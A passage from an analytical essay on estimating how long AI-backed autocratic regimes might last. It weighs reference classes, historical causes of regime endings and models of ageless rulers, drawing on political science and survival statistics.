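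*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) makes the same point about risk estimates in general, using the safety calculations for the Large Hadron Collider as a test case. When an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result is the probability assuming the argument is sound. If the chance of a flaw in the argument is much larger than the calculated probability, the estimate is suspect. Two in a billion is suspect for this reason, since few people would claim to be 99.9999998% sure that AI leaves the risk of a regime's ending unchanged.

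The other count that comes closest to supplying the credence is the sceptic's list of earlier inventions, such as writing, gunpowder, printing and radio, after which regimes kept ending. If these four are the trials and none broke the pattern, Laplace's rule gives a 1/6 chance that the next one will. The exact 95% upper bound is 53% (the rule of three does not work for so few cases). A longer list would lower both figures, but somebody would have to decide which inventions are enough like AI to include. The credence has to come from reasons instead, above all from whether AI would remove the sources of instability that *AGI and Lock-in* identifies, such as ageing and death, foreign intervention and changing values.

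The calculation also limits what those who fear permanent rule can claim. In this example, the forecast can never be much higher than the credence in the exception, so anyone who says that an AI-backed regime is 50% likely to last 1,000 years must be at least 55% confident that it would be exceptional. A third, intermediate hypothesis is that AI might reduce the risk by a factor of ten, to 0.2% a year, which would give a regime a 13.5% chance of lasting 1,000 years. Moving ten percentage points of credence from the old risk to this hypothesis would add about 1.4 points to the forecast, more than the original exception contributed. The possibility that AI only partly reduces the risk may therefore deserve more attention than it usually gets.

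### What a regime's own age tells us

The length of time the regime has lasted is evidence that could eventually change the credence in the exception. Under the old risk, most regimes would be gone within a century, so each further year of survival makes the low-risk hypothesis somewhat more plausible. Starting from the same 99% and 1%, the figures would change as follows.

| Years survived | Credence in the exception | Overall annual risk |
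|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.98% |
| 100 | 7% | 1.86% |
| 200 | 36% | 1.28% |
| 300 | 81% | 0.39% |
| 400 | 97% | 0.07% |

The overall risk falls by more than 95%, even though the risk under each hypothesis stays constant. *The LR1 Lifetime Distribution* (2026) gives the general rule that the risk in a mixed group is the average of the risks of its parts, weighted by how much of each part has survived. The high-risk part shrinks faster, so the average moves towards the low-risk part. *A Compounded Probability Model for Decreasing Hazard and its Inferential Properties* (2020) credits Frank Proschan with introducing mixtures of this kind in 1963.

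If old regimes fall less often than young ones, it may be because regimes entrench themselves over time, or because some were sturdier from the start and the weaker ones have gone. In *Authoritarian reversals and democratic consolidation* (2008), the political scientist Milan Svolik tried to separate two such groups among democracies, those that survive because they are consolidated and those that are not consolidated but survive thanks to favourable circumstances. He looked separately at what makes a democracy consolidate and at when the others fall back into authoritarian rule.

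With an AI-backed regime's age as the evidence, credence in the exception would take about 229 years to reach 50%, which is presumably much too late for anyone hoping to prevent permanent rule.

*Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, offers a rough check that ignores causes. Its rule assumes that we are not observing a thing at a special moment in its life. Under this rule, a regime that is *a* years old has a probability of *a*/1,000 of reaching 1,000 years, which is 7.7% for the 77-year-old People's Republic of China and 0.1% for a regime in its first year. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) shows that the rule is justified only for things with no identifiable time scale. Regimes have several, including the lifespans of their rulers, so Gott's figures are at best a reminder that 2 in a billion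 is an extreme claim.

### Signs of a misused method

Several mistakes are easy to spot in arguments of this kind, whichever side is making them:

- Someone quotes an upper bound as if it were the best estimate. Winkler and colleagues describe what happened when Smith's newborn daughter became the first baby to test positive on an experimental screen, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three's upper bound as the rate of false alarms gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. Their own best estimate of that rate gave 5.3%, so the supposedly cautious figure made the bad outcome look only a third as likely.
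- Someone multiplies several bounds together, perhaps one for seizing power and one for keeping it. As *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns, this compounds the pessimism, and the product is no longer a 95% bound on anything.
- The number of cases includes regimes that have not had time to reach the age in question, or leaves out the ones still in power.
- A few very old survivors, with no recent endings among them, serve as proof that some regimes are permanent. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues cite a comparison of six cancer trials at earlier and later dates, in which the early estimates of average survival could be well off, in a direction nobody could have predicted.
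- The answer is in billionths and makes no allowance for the chance that the model is wrong.
- A forecast of permanent rule depends on a high credence in the exception, and the forecaster gives no reason for it beyond the power of AI in general.
- Someone quotes a bound without its assumption that the cases are independent and alike. Three hundred endings are not 300 independent pieces of evidence if many of them came in waves, as in the Soviet bloc. If they came in 30 waves of ten, the rule of three would give a bound of about 10% instead of 1%. And if the cases are not alike, because some were modern one-party states and others were ancient kingdoms, the bound describes an average regime that may resemble neither.

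## Choosing which past cases to compare with

Forecasters can avoid averaging over very different regimes by comparing an AI-backed regime only with similar past cases, but which cases count as similar depends on how they describe the regime. It would be an autocracy, perhaps a totalitarian one, and it would have a new means of controlling people. Each description puts it in a different reference class, the set of past cases used for a forecast, and regimes end at a different rate in each class. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem.

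The standard advice, given by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach in 1949, is to use the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. A life insurer would rather know the death rate for people of a customer's age and health than the rate for everybody. But no one else matches the customer in every way, as Roth and Tolbert (2025) point out in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*. The insurer has to include people who differ somehow, and the death rate depends on whom it includes.

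They illustrate this with a puzzle about a rodeo. A thousand people attended and only ten paid. Nine of the ten boy scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is a Canadian and a former scout, and nobody else there was both. The probability that he sneaked in is 99% if we compare him with everyone, 10% if we compare him with the scouts and 33% if we compare him with the Canadians. Reichenbach's advice doesn't help us choose between the scouts and the Canadians, because neither group contains the other.

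We can tell from these figures that Alfred paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so at least one of them was both a scout and a Canadian, and that can only be Alfred. We had to work this out from how the groups overlapped, because we couldn't have learned it from any of the three rates.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the problem arises for every leading interpretation of probability, including the one that treats a probability as a personal degree of belief. Someone who gives an AI-backed regime a 10% chance of lasting a century still needs a reason for choosing that number. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) likewise identifies the real difficulty as knowing which objective considerations should constrain such beliefs.

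Statistics can help with part of the choice. A University of Kent blog describes a proposal by the legal scholar Edward Cheng to compare reference classes using Akaike's information criterion, which balances how well a model fits the data against its complexity. This could show whether separating military juntas from one-party states improves predictions about past regimes, but not which of them an AGI-run state would resemble, since the data include no such states.

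### Four classes for an AI-backed regime

Sceptics usually compare an AI-backed regime with all regimes, or at least all autocracies, which gives them the most data and little room to pick convenient cases. This comparison also makes permanence look unlikely, since autocratic regimes since 1946 have lasted only about 14 years on average. But that average combines very different kinds of regime. Inkstick's *Revolutions and Lasting Change Part II* reports research by Jean Lachapelle, Steven Levitsky, Lucan Way and Adam Casey, who found that autocracies that came out of revolutions averaged nearly 40 years in power, compared with 15 for the rest. If these were complete lifespans and the annual risk of ending were constant, about 8% of the revolutionary regimes would last a century, but only about one in a thousand of the others. The real gap is probably larger, because the revolutionary regimes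 of China, Cuba and Vietnam are still in power.

People who want a closer match to the feared regime may choose totalitarian regimes. The trouble is that there are few of them, and the answer depends heavily on what counts as an ending. Take Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union, Communist China and North Korea. We can count how long each party held power, or we can count only totalitarian rule and treat it as ending with Stalin's death in the Soviet Union and Mao's in China. (The table takes Stalin's rule as 27 years.)

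| What is counted | Endings | Years in power | Annual risk of ending | Chance of lasting a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule by the party | 2 | 241 | 0.8% | 43% |
| Totalitarian rule | 3 | 144 | 2.1% | 12% |
| Totalitarian rule, without North Korea | 3 | 66 | 4.5% | 1% |

The estimated chance of lasting a century ranges from 1% to 43%, although all the figures come from the same few countries. The last row is wrong because it leaves out a case that has not yet ended. The first two rows are both defensible, but their estimates are very imprecise because they are based on only two or three endings.

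Regimes that gained a new technology of control are another natural comparison. Nazi Germany had state radio and used punched-card machines to process its censuses, yet it lasted only 12 years. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) cites an estimate that East Germany had one spy for every 66 citizens, and its regime fell after about 40 years. A sceptic can fairly conclude that knowing a lot about its population is not enough to keep a regime in power. But foreign armies destroyed the Nazi regime, and the East German regime lost Moscow's protection, so neither case isolates the effect of the technology.

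Evidence on digital tools is more recent and more mixed. Frantz and colleagues found that dictatorships using more digital repression, such as online censorship and AI surveillance, faced a lower risk of protest. These dictatorships also tended to last longer, but the link was small and not statistically significant, and the data covered a fairly short period. Frantz and colleagues say they cannot establish whether the link is causal. Yet Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright (2020), in *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy*, an article for a wider audience, state that digital autocracies have grown "far more durable" than earlier or less technologically capable ones. The working paper by Frantz and colleagues is the better guide to what the data can support.

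The tools could also backfire. Anastasopoulos and Lian, in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that a surveillance system will flag innocent people, which breeds grievances, and miss some real opponents, which can give rulers a false sense of stability. Their argument does not show that digital autocracies are short-lived, and many are too new for anyone to know. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) cites a March 2026 study that found 11 African governments had spent more than $2 billion on AI-powered surveillance. It will be decades before we can tell how many of those governments the spending kept in power.

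People who fear permanent rule may prefer to compare "every regime ends" with other long-standing patterns that a technology ended. Nobody had flown until 1783, when people went up in a balloon built by the Montgolfier brothers. Until the electric telegraph, a detailed message could rarely cross a continent faster than a horse. In both cases, a record thousands of years long was a poor guide to the future.

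This class shows that a long record can break, but we can't use it to estimate how often that happens. For that, we would need to know how many regularities people expected technology to end and how many of them survived. We remember the balloon and the telegraph, but there is no list of the regularities that inventions left intact. Human mortality is one of them, since no medical advance so far has ended it.

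### Is democracy a passing phase?

The rise of democracy may be another example of technology ending a historical pattern. For most of the past five thousand years, nearly all states were dictatorships. Democracy became common only in the past two hundred years or so, and someone in the year 1000 reasoning from the historical record would have had no reason to expect it.

The same record can be used to argue that modern democracy will not last. Two centuries is short compared with five thousand years, and plenty of social trends have reversed after about that long. Democracy in ancient Greece faded after a few centuries. Witch-hunting in Europe took off in the sixteenth century and had almost vanished by the early eighteenth. But the spread of Christianity and Islam has not reversed after well over a thousand years, and neither has the rise of states. The argument's weak point is that nobody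 has a representative list of social trends, so it is hard to say what share of those that reach two hundred years go on to last a thousand.

A theory of why democracy spread strengthens the argument, though the theory is hard to confirm. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites resist democracy less when they have less to lose from it and more to fear from revolt. Industry probably changed both, because a car factory is harder to divide among the poor than an estate, and workers crowded into cities can strike or riot. If machines did nearly all work, including policing, then strikes and riots would lose most of their force, and elites would have less reason to share power.

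The long record is awkward for a sceptic who relies on it. Individual regimes ended, but dictatorship as a form of government persisted for thousands of years because one dictatorship usually followed another. So even if the sceptic is right that any particular AI-backed regime will end, people might still live under a long series of them, and would take little comfort in no single regime being permanent.

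### Kirkpatrick's failed induction

Some people have used the record to predict that regimes would last. In *Dictatorships & Double Standards* (1979), Jeane Kirkpatrick, who later became Ronald Reagan's ambassador to the United Nations, argued that traditional autocracies sometimes became democracies, but that no revolutionary socialist or Communist society ever had. She concluded that the century's history "provides no grounds for expecting that radical totalitarian regimes will transform themselves".

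The record she cited was accurate and substantial. The fourteen longest-established Communist regimes of 1979, from the Soviet Union to Cuba, had been in power for a combined total of roughly 480 years, and none had become a democracy. If we treat each of those years as an independent trial, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.6% on the chance that a regime democratises in a given year. Even at that rate, we would expect only about one of the fourteen to democratise in the next twelve years. In fact, Poland, Hungary, Czechoslovakia and East Germany all had elected governments led by non-Communists by the end of 1990, and the Soviet Union broke up a year later.

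The calculation failed mainly because the cases were not independent. Several of these regimes relied on the threat of Soviet intervention, and they became vulnerable together once Moscow was unwilling to send troops. Their combined 480 years in power also came before that change, so they were a poor guide to what followed, as the daily feedings of Russell's chicken were before the farmer killed it.

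Kirkpatrick did much better when she compared countries. She thought liberalisation was likelier in Brazil, Argentina and Chile than in Cuba, in Taiwan than in mainland China, and in South Korea than in North Korea. The five non-Communist countries are now democracies, while the three Communist regimes are still in power. (Her other pair, Zaire and Angola, gives her less support.) She expected this difference because many traditional autocracies already allowed some opposition and political participation, and could gradually allow more. Lachapelle and his co-authors found that revolutionary autocracies last longer, which fits her ranking fairly well. Her classes were therefore useful for ranking regimes by durability, but not for estimating how long they would last.

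The events of 1989 to 1991 show that some regimes of this kind can end quickly after decades without any sign of democracy. They do not show that all of them will, since those in Cuba, China and North Korea survived. They are also weak evidence about a regime without a foreign patron, because the loss of one was a large part of what happened in Eastern Europe.

### A roulette wheel that stops

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), an essay on whether present actions can shape the very long run, the philosopher William MacAskill responds to the argument that we should expect civilisation to stay in flux because it always has been. He replies that a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always ends up in one slot, and that a ball rolling over hills may keep changing speed and direction until it settles in a valley.

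The roulette analogy shows that a long period of change can end, but not that history will settle. We know a roulette ball will stop because we understand friction and have watched other wheels, whereas we have only one human history to observe, and it is still under way. Some systems, such as the weather, have kept changing for billions of years. So MacAskill also needs a reason to think that history is more like the wheel than like the weather.

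MacAskill's reason is that the causes of past change may disappear. Rulers have died, failed to pass on their values, made mistakes and faced rebellions, and he thinks advanced technology could let future rulers prevent all of these. New inventions have also upset existing powers, but they would stop at what he calls technological maturity, when a civilisation has discovered essentially everything it could. Foreign rivals might disappear under a single world power, or be unable to conquer one another if defence became much easier than attack. He acknowledges that castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage, but argues that more advanced technology could make the advantage last.

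This is a much better argument than the roulette wheel, but it is about something slightly different from permanent rule. MacAskill is mainly concerned with whether values persist, which he considers far more important than whether a particular regime does. He allows that government might change dramatically after America or China came to dominate the world, even if it still mattered in the long run which one did. Values could therefore become fixed without any one regime lasting 1,000 years. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of the essay, objected that if several undying institutions with conflicting values competed, something like natural selection might continue among them and nothing might be settled. MacAskill's case is strongest if one power dominates or if none can conquer another.

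Sceptics can answer that people have often said "this time is different" about a new technology, as they did recently about the internet. As Frantz and colleagues describe, many analysts expected it to spread democracy, and social media did help to bring down long-ruling dictators in Egypt, Libya, Tunisia and Yemen in the early 2010s. Other autocrats then learned to use the same technology for censorship and surveillance, and the optimism faded. People had overestimated how much the internet would weaken dictators, which suggests some caution about claims that AI will make them invincible.

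But this answer also involves a choice of reference class. It compares AI with technologies that people made exaggerated claims about, so it is better evidence of how reliable such claims are than of what AI can do. Some claims of this kind were correct, since industrial technology did end thousands of years in which most people lived by farming. The sceptic's answer is a good reason to ask for details, but once someone names a cause that has ended past regimes and explains how AI would remove it, the sceptic has to address that explanation.

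### Did they face the same dangers?

All these comparisons can be judged by how far the past cases faced the same causes of ending as the new case would, however alike or unlike the cases are in other ways. Child deaths in 1750 are a poor guide to whether a vaccinated child today will die of smallpox. They are a somewhat better guide to whether the child will drown, since water is as dangerous as it was.

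The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed a stricter standard: a reference class so uniform that dividing it further would not change the probability. Roth and Tolbert note that nobody can confirm this with finite data, because there are always more ways to divide the cases. The shared-causes test is easier to apply, but it depends on knowing why past regimes ended, which historians often disagree about.

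The result of the test depends on the kind of AI-backed regime. A government that uses AI only to watch people still needs soldiers and police to act on what it learns, and Lian (2026) stresses in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that these people can shirk, defect or disobey. Such a government also has ageing rulers and foreign rivals. Because it faces nearly all the dangers that past autocracies faced, their record is a good basis for a forecast. The record of today's digital autocracies should be an even better basis once it is long enough.

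The record of past regimes would be less useful for a state with AI soldiers and police, because past regimes could fall when their human enforcers refused orders. It would still be relevant to the danger of invasion. A world government with AI enforcers would have no foreign states to invade it either, so the rates at which past regimes ended would be a poor guide to how long it would last. It might not last long, but a forecast would have to rest on other evidence, including evidence about dangers that no past regime faced.

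By this test, flight and the telegraph are poor comparisons for every kind of AI-backed regime. The reasons people couldn't fly, for example, have nothing to do with the reasons governments fall. These examples are a reasonable answer to the claim that a pattern thousands of years old cannot break, but we cannot use them to estimate how likely this one is to break.

### Spotting a class chosen to fit the conclusion

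With so many classes available, it is easy to pick one that gives the answer you wanted. A common sign of this is that the membership rule changes when a counterexample turns up. A defender of Kirkpatrick could say that Poland was no longer totalitarian by 1989, or that the Communist regimes did not transform themselves, because Western resolve brought them down, as Crisis Magazine's *Dictatorships and Single Standards* claimed. Either point might be true, but if a regime always stops counting as totalitarian just before it falls, then no totalitarian regime can ever fall. Sceptics can do something similar by counting Mao's death as the end of a regime while treating the Communist Party's 77 years in power as irrelevant.

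Applying a standard to only one side is also suspicious. A person who dismisses every fallen dictatorship because it had no AGI cannot then cite Stalin's hold on power as evidence that an AI-backed dictator would be secure, since Stalin had no AGI either. Likewise, a sceptic who counts the fall of Bronze Age kingdoms as evidence should not reject the rise of democracy as too remote to matter.

The best safeguard is to write down the rule for which regimes to include before looking at how long they lasted, and to have someone who does not know the purpose apply it. Few people arguing about AI and dictatorship will do this. A quicker check is to change the class slightly and see how much the forecast changes. If it moves from 1% to 43%, as it did for the four totalitarian countries, anyone who quotes only one of those figures should explain why that way of counting best matches the dangers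 the new regime would face.

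## Sorting past endings by cause

To judge whether an AI-backed regime would face the same dangers as past ones, we need to know what those dangers were and roughly how often each ended a regime. *AGI and Lock-in* groups the reasons for past instability under four headings, but political scientists have sorted hundreds of regime endings into rather different categories.

### Four sources of instability

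Foreign intervention is the most obvious cause. The Aztec empire had lasted about a century when Spanish conquistadors and their local allies destroyed it. Outsiders can also unsettle a government without invading. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated. Its government took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853, presumably because it feared a war with better-armed foreigners. The Tokugawa shoguns fell fifteen years later.

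People in power age and die, and their successors may want different things. An autocracy faces this risk whenever a ruler dies, and a democracy faces it all the time, as younger voters replace older ones.

Technological and social change can favour new values. Farming let large groups live close together, which favoured hierarchy over equality, and the printing press helped spread Protestantism.

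Internal rebellion covers coups and revolutions, and Finnveden and colleagues distinguish two ways it can succeed. In the first, the regime's own soldiers or security forces launch the coup, or stand by when they could have stopped it. In the second, the rebels win even though the regime's supporters oppose them throughout.

The paper suggests how each source might stop applying. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and AGI systems would not age. An already dominant coalition would have little to fear from new inventions, and it could use AI in place of soldiers who might rebel.

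Finnveden and colleagues say that the four sources on their list can overlap and that there may be others. They use the list only to argue that the instability of past regimes is weak evidence against the possibility of lasting rule. Finding a fifth source would therefore not refute the paper, and showing that all four had been dealt with would not establish that a regime would last.

### How dictators and regimes fell

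In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik (2012) examined how dictators lost power between 1946 and 2008. Roughly two-thirds left by non-constitutional means. Of the 303 in this group whose fate he could establish, coups removed 205 (68%), popular uprisings 32 (11%) and foreign intervention 16 (5%). Another 30 (10%) stepped down under public pressure to democratise, and assassins killed the remaining 20 (7%). Insiders have evidently been a greater danger to dictators than popular uprisings. Using Svolik's data, *Revolutions and the Military* (Koehler and Albrecht, 2019) found that the military took part in 82.5% of the cases where rivals within the elite removed a dictator.

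These figures describe rulers, though, and a coup that replaces one general with another may leave the regime in place. Geddes and colleagues found that the regime fell with the dictator less than half the time. The 303 also leave out dictators who died of natural causes, so we cannot use these figures to judge how much a ruler's death matters.

Djuve and colleagues sort the endings of regimes into 13 kinds. Coups are again the most common if we combine those by soldiers with those by others, such as courtiers or party members. The largest single kind, though, is a change that the sitting rulers directed themselves, other than liberalisation, such as turning a monarchy into a republic. Military coups are almost as frequent, followed by liberalisation guided by the rulers and then defeat in a war between states. Popular uprisings are further down, and the natural death of the leader is last.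 The researchers' timelines for Mexico, Russia, France, Serbia and China together contain more than 90 endings, and they attribute only one, in China, mainly to a leader's natural death.

Changes that rulers directed are hard to fit into the four sources, and some of them barely support the historical induction. Djuve (2021), in *Regime Transitions Revisited*, a dissertation based on the same data, found that incumbents have led over half of all regime changes since the mid-1990s. One of her examples is Belarus in 1996, when Alexander Lukashenko amended the constitution to consolidate his personal rule. The old regime ended by her definition, but Lukashenko was still president 25 years later. This ending would not reassure someone who fears permanent rule, so any estimate of how often regimes lose power should leave out such cases, or at least count them separately.

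Other changes of this kind are responses to pressure. Rulers may negotiate a move to democracy because they expect to lose power anyway, and then the real cause is the threat they were responding to. Or they may miscalculate. *Democracy by Mistake* (2020), a study of every democratisation since 1800, attributes more than two-thirds of them to errors by rulers who were trying to prevent democracy. Bad judgement may have helped cause many of the endings we would classify as rebellion or war, although it is not one of the four sources.

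More generally, "coup" and "uprising" describe how a regime ended, but not why. Djuve and colleagues found that slow economic growth made an ending by coup or uprising more likely, but not a change guided by the rulers. Higher incomes went with fewer uprisings in particular. They estimated that, other things being equal, the odds of losing a regime to an uprising were roughly a third lower in a country with twice the income per head. An economic slump can therefore bring down a regime through a coup or an uprising, and preventing one does not remove the slump that could lead to the other.

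The mix of endings also depends on the period. Wars between states ended unusually many regimes around the time of Napoleon and again around the Second World War, while coups were most frequent in the 1960s and 1970s. Counts that start in 1946, as Svolik's do, miss Hitler's regime and nearly all those his armies overthrew, so they probably make foreign conquest look less dangerous than it has been over the longer run.

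### Coup or revolution?

In early 2011 huge crowds in Egypt demanded that Hosni Mubarak resign, and after eighteen days the generals took over. Koehler and Albrecht classify this as a coup, though most people remember it as a revolution. They also classify the fall of Nicolae Ceaușescu in Romania in 1989 as a coup.

Koehler and Albrecht looked for mass uprisings that seriously threatened an undemocratic government. To qualify, protests had to involve more than 50,000 people or 3% of the population, include more than one social group, target the ruler and last at least a week, unless repression or a resignation cut them short. They found 77 such uprisings between 1945 and 2014. The military staged a coup in 22 of them, and every coup succeeded. Senior officers led 18 of the coups. Koehler and Albrecht argue that these officers were mostly trying to save their own positions and the rest of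 the regime by getting rid of the ruler.

So it is fair to call the 22 cases coups, because soldiers removed the ruler, and also fair to call most of them uprisings, because the soldiers would probably not have acted without the crowds. Djuve and colleagues record every process that contributed to an ending and then choose the one that mattered most. The choice is sometimes difficult. In Montenegro in 1918, with Allied and Serbian forces occupying the country, an assembly voted to join the new kingdom that later became Yugoslavia. Djuve and colleagues code this mainly as a change that Montenegrins directed themselves, but acknowledge the case for calling it foreign intervention.

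In their own check, a second researcher independently coded 52 regimes in six Latin American countries, most of them picked because they looked difficult. The two researchers agreed on both the end date and the kind of ending for 39 regimes, and on only the date for another five. They therefore disagreed about the kind of ending in roughly one in nine of the 44 cases where their dates matched. This is reasonable for hard cases, but it means small differences between categories should not carry much weight.

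For a forecast about AI, the more useful question is whether the regime would have survived if its enforcers (the soldiers, police and officials who carry out its orders) had obeyed. Koehler and Albrecht note that the Arab Spring uprisings toppled rulers only where the military deserted them. On that evidence, Mubarak might well have survived with obedient troops, whether we call his fall an uprising or a coup. The distinction matters more if AI could control crowds but human generals remained in command, because such a regime would be much safer from uprisings but hardly any safer from coups.

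### Taking causes away

Once we sort past endings by cause, we can estimate how long regimes would last without some of those causes. People have used this method, cause subtraction, on human deaths since 1760, when the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli calculated that eliminating smallpox would add about three years to life expectancy at birth.

Here is an invented example. Suppose that a set of regimes ruled for 2,000 years between them and that 100 of them ended:

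- 48 through a coup by insiders
- 16 through an uprising that the enforcers failed to stop
- 14 through generational turnover, as younger people with different values replaced older ones
- 10 through defeat by a foreign power
- 6 through the ruler's death
- 6 through something else

Dividing each number by 2,000 gives the annual risk from each cause. Coups contribute 2.4%, uprisings 0.8%, generational turnover 0.7%, foreign defeat 0.5%, and the ruler's death and other causes 0.3% each. The total is 5% a year, so the mean lifespan is 1/0.05, or 20 years. If removing one cause leaves the other risks unchanged, we can subtract its risk from the total and divide 1 by the result to get the new mean lifespan.

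| Causes removed so far | Annual risk left | Mean lifespan | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 20 years | 0.6% | Practically zero |
| Ruler's death | 4.7% | 21 years | 0.8% | Practically zero |
| Also coups and uprisings | 1.5% | 67 years | 22% | 1 in 3.7 million |
| Also generational turnover | 0.8% | 125 years | 45% | 1 in 3,100 |
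| Also foreign defeat | 0.3% | 333 years | 74% | 5% |

The figure for coups is at least realistic in size. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* reports 491 attempts in more than 12,000 country-years since 1950. About half succeeded, so the rate of successful coups was around 2% a year. That rate includes democracies and coups that changed only the ruler, so it is only a rough check. The other figures only illustrate the method.

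If rulers never died but every other cause remained, the mean regime lifespan would rise by only about a year, because something else would usually end the regime before long. But if all the other named causes had already been removed, the ruler's death would account for half of the remaining risk, and removing it would double the mean from 167 years to 333. Removing foreign defeat adds about two years if it is removed first and 208 if it is removed last. A cause that hardly mattered in the past could therefore be decisive for a regime that had dealt with the rest, so the fact that few regimes have ended that way doesn't show that the cause is unimportant over 1,000 years.

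Even with every named cause removed, the chance of lasting 1,000 years is only about 5%, because six of the 100 endings came from something else. An even chance requires an annual risk of about 0.07%, so the regime would have to remove more than three-quarters of the remaining risk too. That is hard to plan for, because the category consists of whatever didn't fit elsewhere. The example helps sceptics, who can accept everything AI is supposed to do about coups, uprisings, ageing and war and still expect the regime to end. But they would have conceded a lot, because a regime with a mean lifespan of 333 years would outlast nearly every autocracy in the modern data.

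The table also assumes that each cause disappears completely. If AI removed only 90% of the risk from each named cause, the remaining risk of a regime ending would be 0.77% a year. The mean lifespan would then be 130 years, and the chance of lasting 1,000 years would be about 1 in 2,300. Whether a regime could rule permanently therefore depends heavily on whether its safeguards work nearly always or only most of the time.

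### When causes affect each other

Cause subtraction is weak because it assumes that removing one cause leaves the others unchanged. If a ruler stopped ageing, an heir who would have waited ten years for the throne might stage a coup rather than wait forever. Some heirs are already too impatient to wait for a ruler to die. In 1995, Qatar's crown prince deposed his father, the emir, who was abroad. That coup did not end the regime, because the same family kept ruling, but another coup might.

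In the invented example, removing the ruler's death as a cause lowers the regime's annual risk of ending by 0.3 percentage points. Frustrated heirs would cancel this gain if they raised the annual risk of a coup by an eighth, from 2.4% to 2.7%. If they raised it by a quarter, to 3%, the regime's mean lifespan would fall to about 19 years, less than when rulers were mortal.

Protection against ordinary coups may also leave a regime more exposed to mass uprisings. Koehler and Albrecht found that rulers whom the military ousted during a mass uprising had been in office for ten and a half years on average, twice as long as the victims of ordinary coups. Their countries had also gone about twice as long since the last coup. Koehler and Albrecht think these rulers had lasted partly by making coups difficult, and had then stayed until the public tired of them. If so, the risk of an uprising grows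 with time in office, and a regime that prevented coups would face a higher risk from uprisings than the table accounts for. The comparison doesn't prove this, because long-lasting rulers differ from the others in many ways.

Causes can also depend on each other in a way that favours the regime. Some endings happen only when two things go wrong together, as when a losing war turns the army against the government. Suppose five of the 48 coups in the example would not have happened without such a war. Removing foreign defeat would then prevent 15 endings, although only ten are listed under that heading. The same could be true of uprisings that succeeded because soldiers changed sides. Sorting each ending under a single cause hides these cases, so there is good reason to keep the fuller record by Djuve and colleagues, which lists every contributing process.

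More data of the same kind would not show whether the causes are independent. In 1975 the statistician Anastasios Tsiatis proved that independent causes could have produced any record of when each case ended and from what. To find out, we need to know how the causes work, for instance what heirs do when a ruler refuses to retire. Where we don't know this, we can vary the assumption and see how the forecast changes. If removing all the named causes doubled the risk from everything else, from 0.3% to 0.6% a year, the chance of lasting 1,000 years would drop from 5% to about 0.24%.

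## Judging what changes if rulers do not die

A ruler's death forces a succession, which can change a regime's direction or bring it down. People who fear permanent rule argue that AI could prevent both outcomes. It could speed up medical research until doctors can halt ageing, allow a digital copy of the ruler's mind to govern, or take over as a successor built to pursue the ruler's goals.

A ruler whose body did not age could still die in a plane crash, whereas a digital ruler could keep backups. An AI successor could prevent the change of direction that often follows a ruler's death. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill describes how a dominant power might arrange this by training an AGI to enforce a constitution, storing copies in several places, and periodically reloading the original to check that later versions still had the same goals. He compares this to calling up the ghosts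 of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

### Stalin without ageing

MacAskill also imagines that in the 1950s Stalin had uploaded his mind or trained an AGI to imitate his personality very closely. Stalin could then have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo (the party's top committee), the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill argues that such a regime could last indefinitely unless outsiders interfered.

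This example removes much more than ageing. A regime staffed by copies of one man would also have no disobedient soldiers and no younger officials with new ideas, so we cannot tell how much of its stability would come from the ruler's long life. The copies also might not cooperate. Stalin wanted power for himself and killed many colleagues who might have competed for it, and a copy of him in charge of the secret police might want the top job too. The plan would work better with AIs that wanted the original Stalin to rule, but those would be loyal servants rather than copies.

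Caplan considered a simpler case, in which Stalin did not age. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast (2018) that he thought there was an 80% chance Stalin would still be ruling Russia. Stalin had then been dead for 65 years, so the estimate implies an annual risk of losing power of about 0.34%. Even at that low rate, his chance of staying in power for 1,000 years would be about 3%.

Data on long-serving dictators point to a much higher risk. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) studied 181 authoritarian leaders, excluding monarchs, who held power at some point between 1992 and 2019. Those aged 65 or over who had ruled for at least 20 years and had concentrated power in their own hands ended up ruling for 36 years on average, and half of them died in office. If they lasted about 16 years beyond the twenty-year mark, roughly 6% left office each year, about half of them for reasons other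 than death.

At a 3% annual risk of losing power, an ageless Stalin would have about a one-in-seven chance of still ruling after 65 years. This is a rough calculation, and Caplan could fairly reply that Stalin had a firmer grip on power than most of these men. But for the 80% estimate to be right, Stalin's annual risk would have to have been about a ninth of theirs.

### Sandberg's four extra years

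Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford University, disagreed with Caplan in a later episode of the same podcast. He had used a database of political leaders to estimate how long they would stay in power if they did not age. His method was a Cox proportional hazards model, which medical researchers often use to study survival.

A simple version of such a model gives a leader's risk of losing power as *h*₀(*t*) × e^(*βa*), where *h*₀(*t*) is the baseline risk after *t* years in office, *a* is the leader's age, and *β* measures how strongly age affects the risk. If *β* were 0.05, being ten years older would raise the risk by about 65%. After estimating *β* from real leaders, a researcher can hold a leader's age fixed and calculate how much longer the leader would stay in power.

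Sandberg found that authoritarian leaders would hold power for about four years longer on average, up from an average of around twelve. He said a new dictator typically faces a high risk of losing power, which falls as he gets rid of competitors and later rises slowly, partly because he is ageing. Most dictators lose power to people around them before age becomes the main risk.

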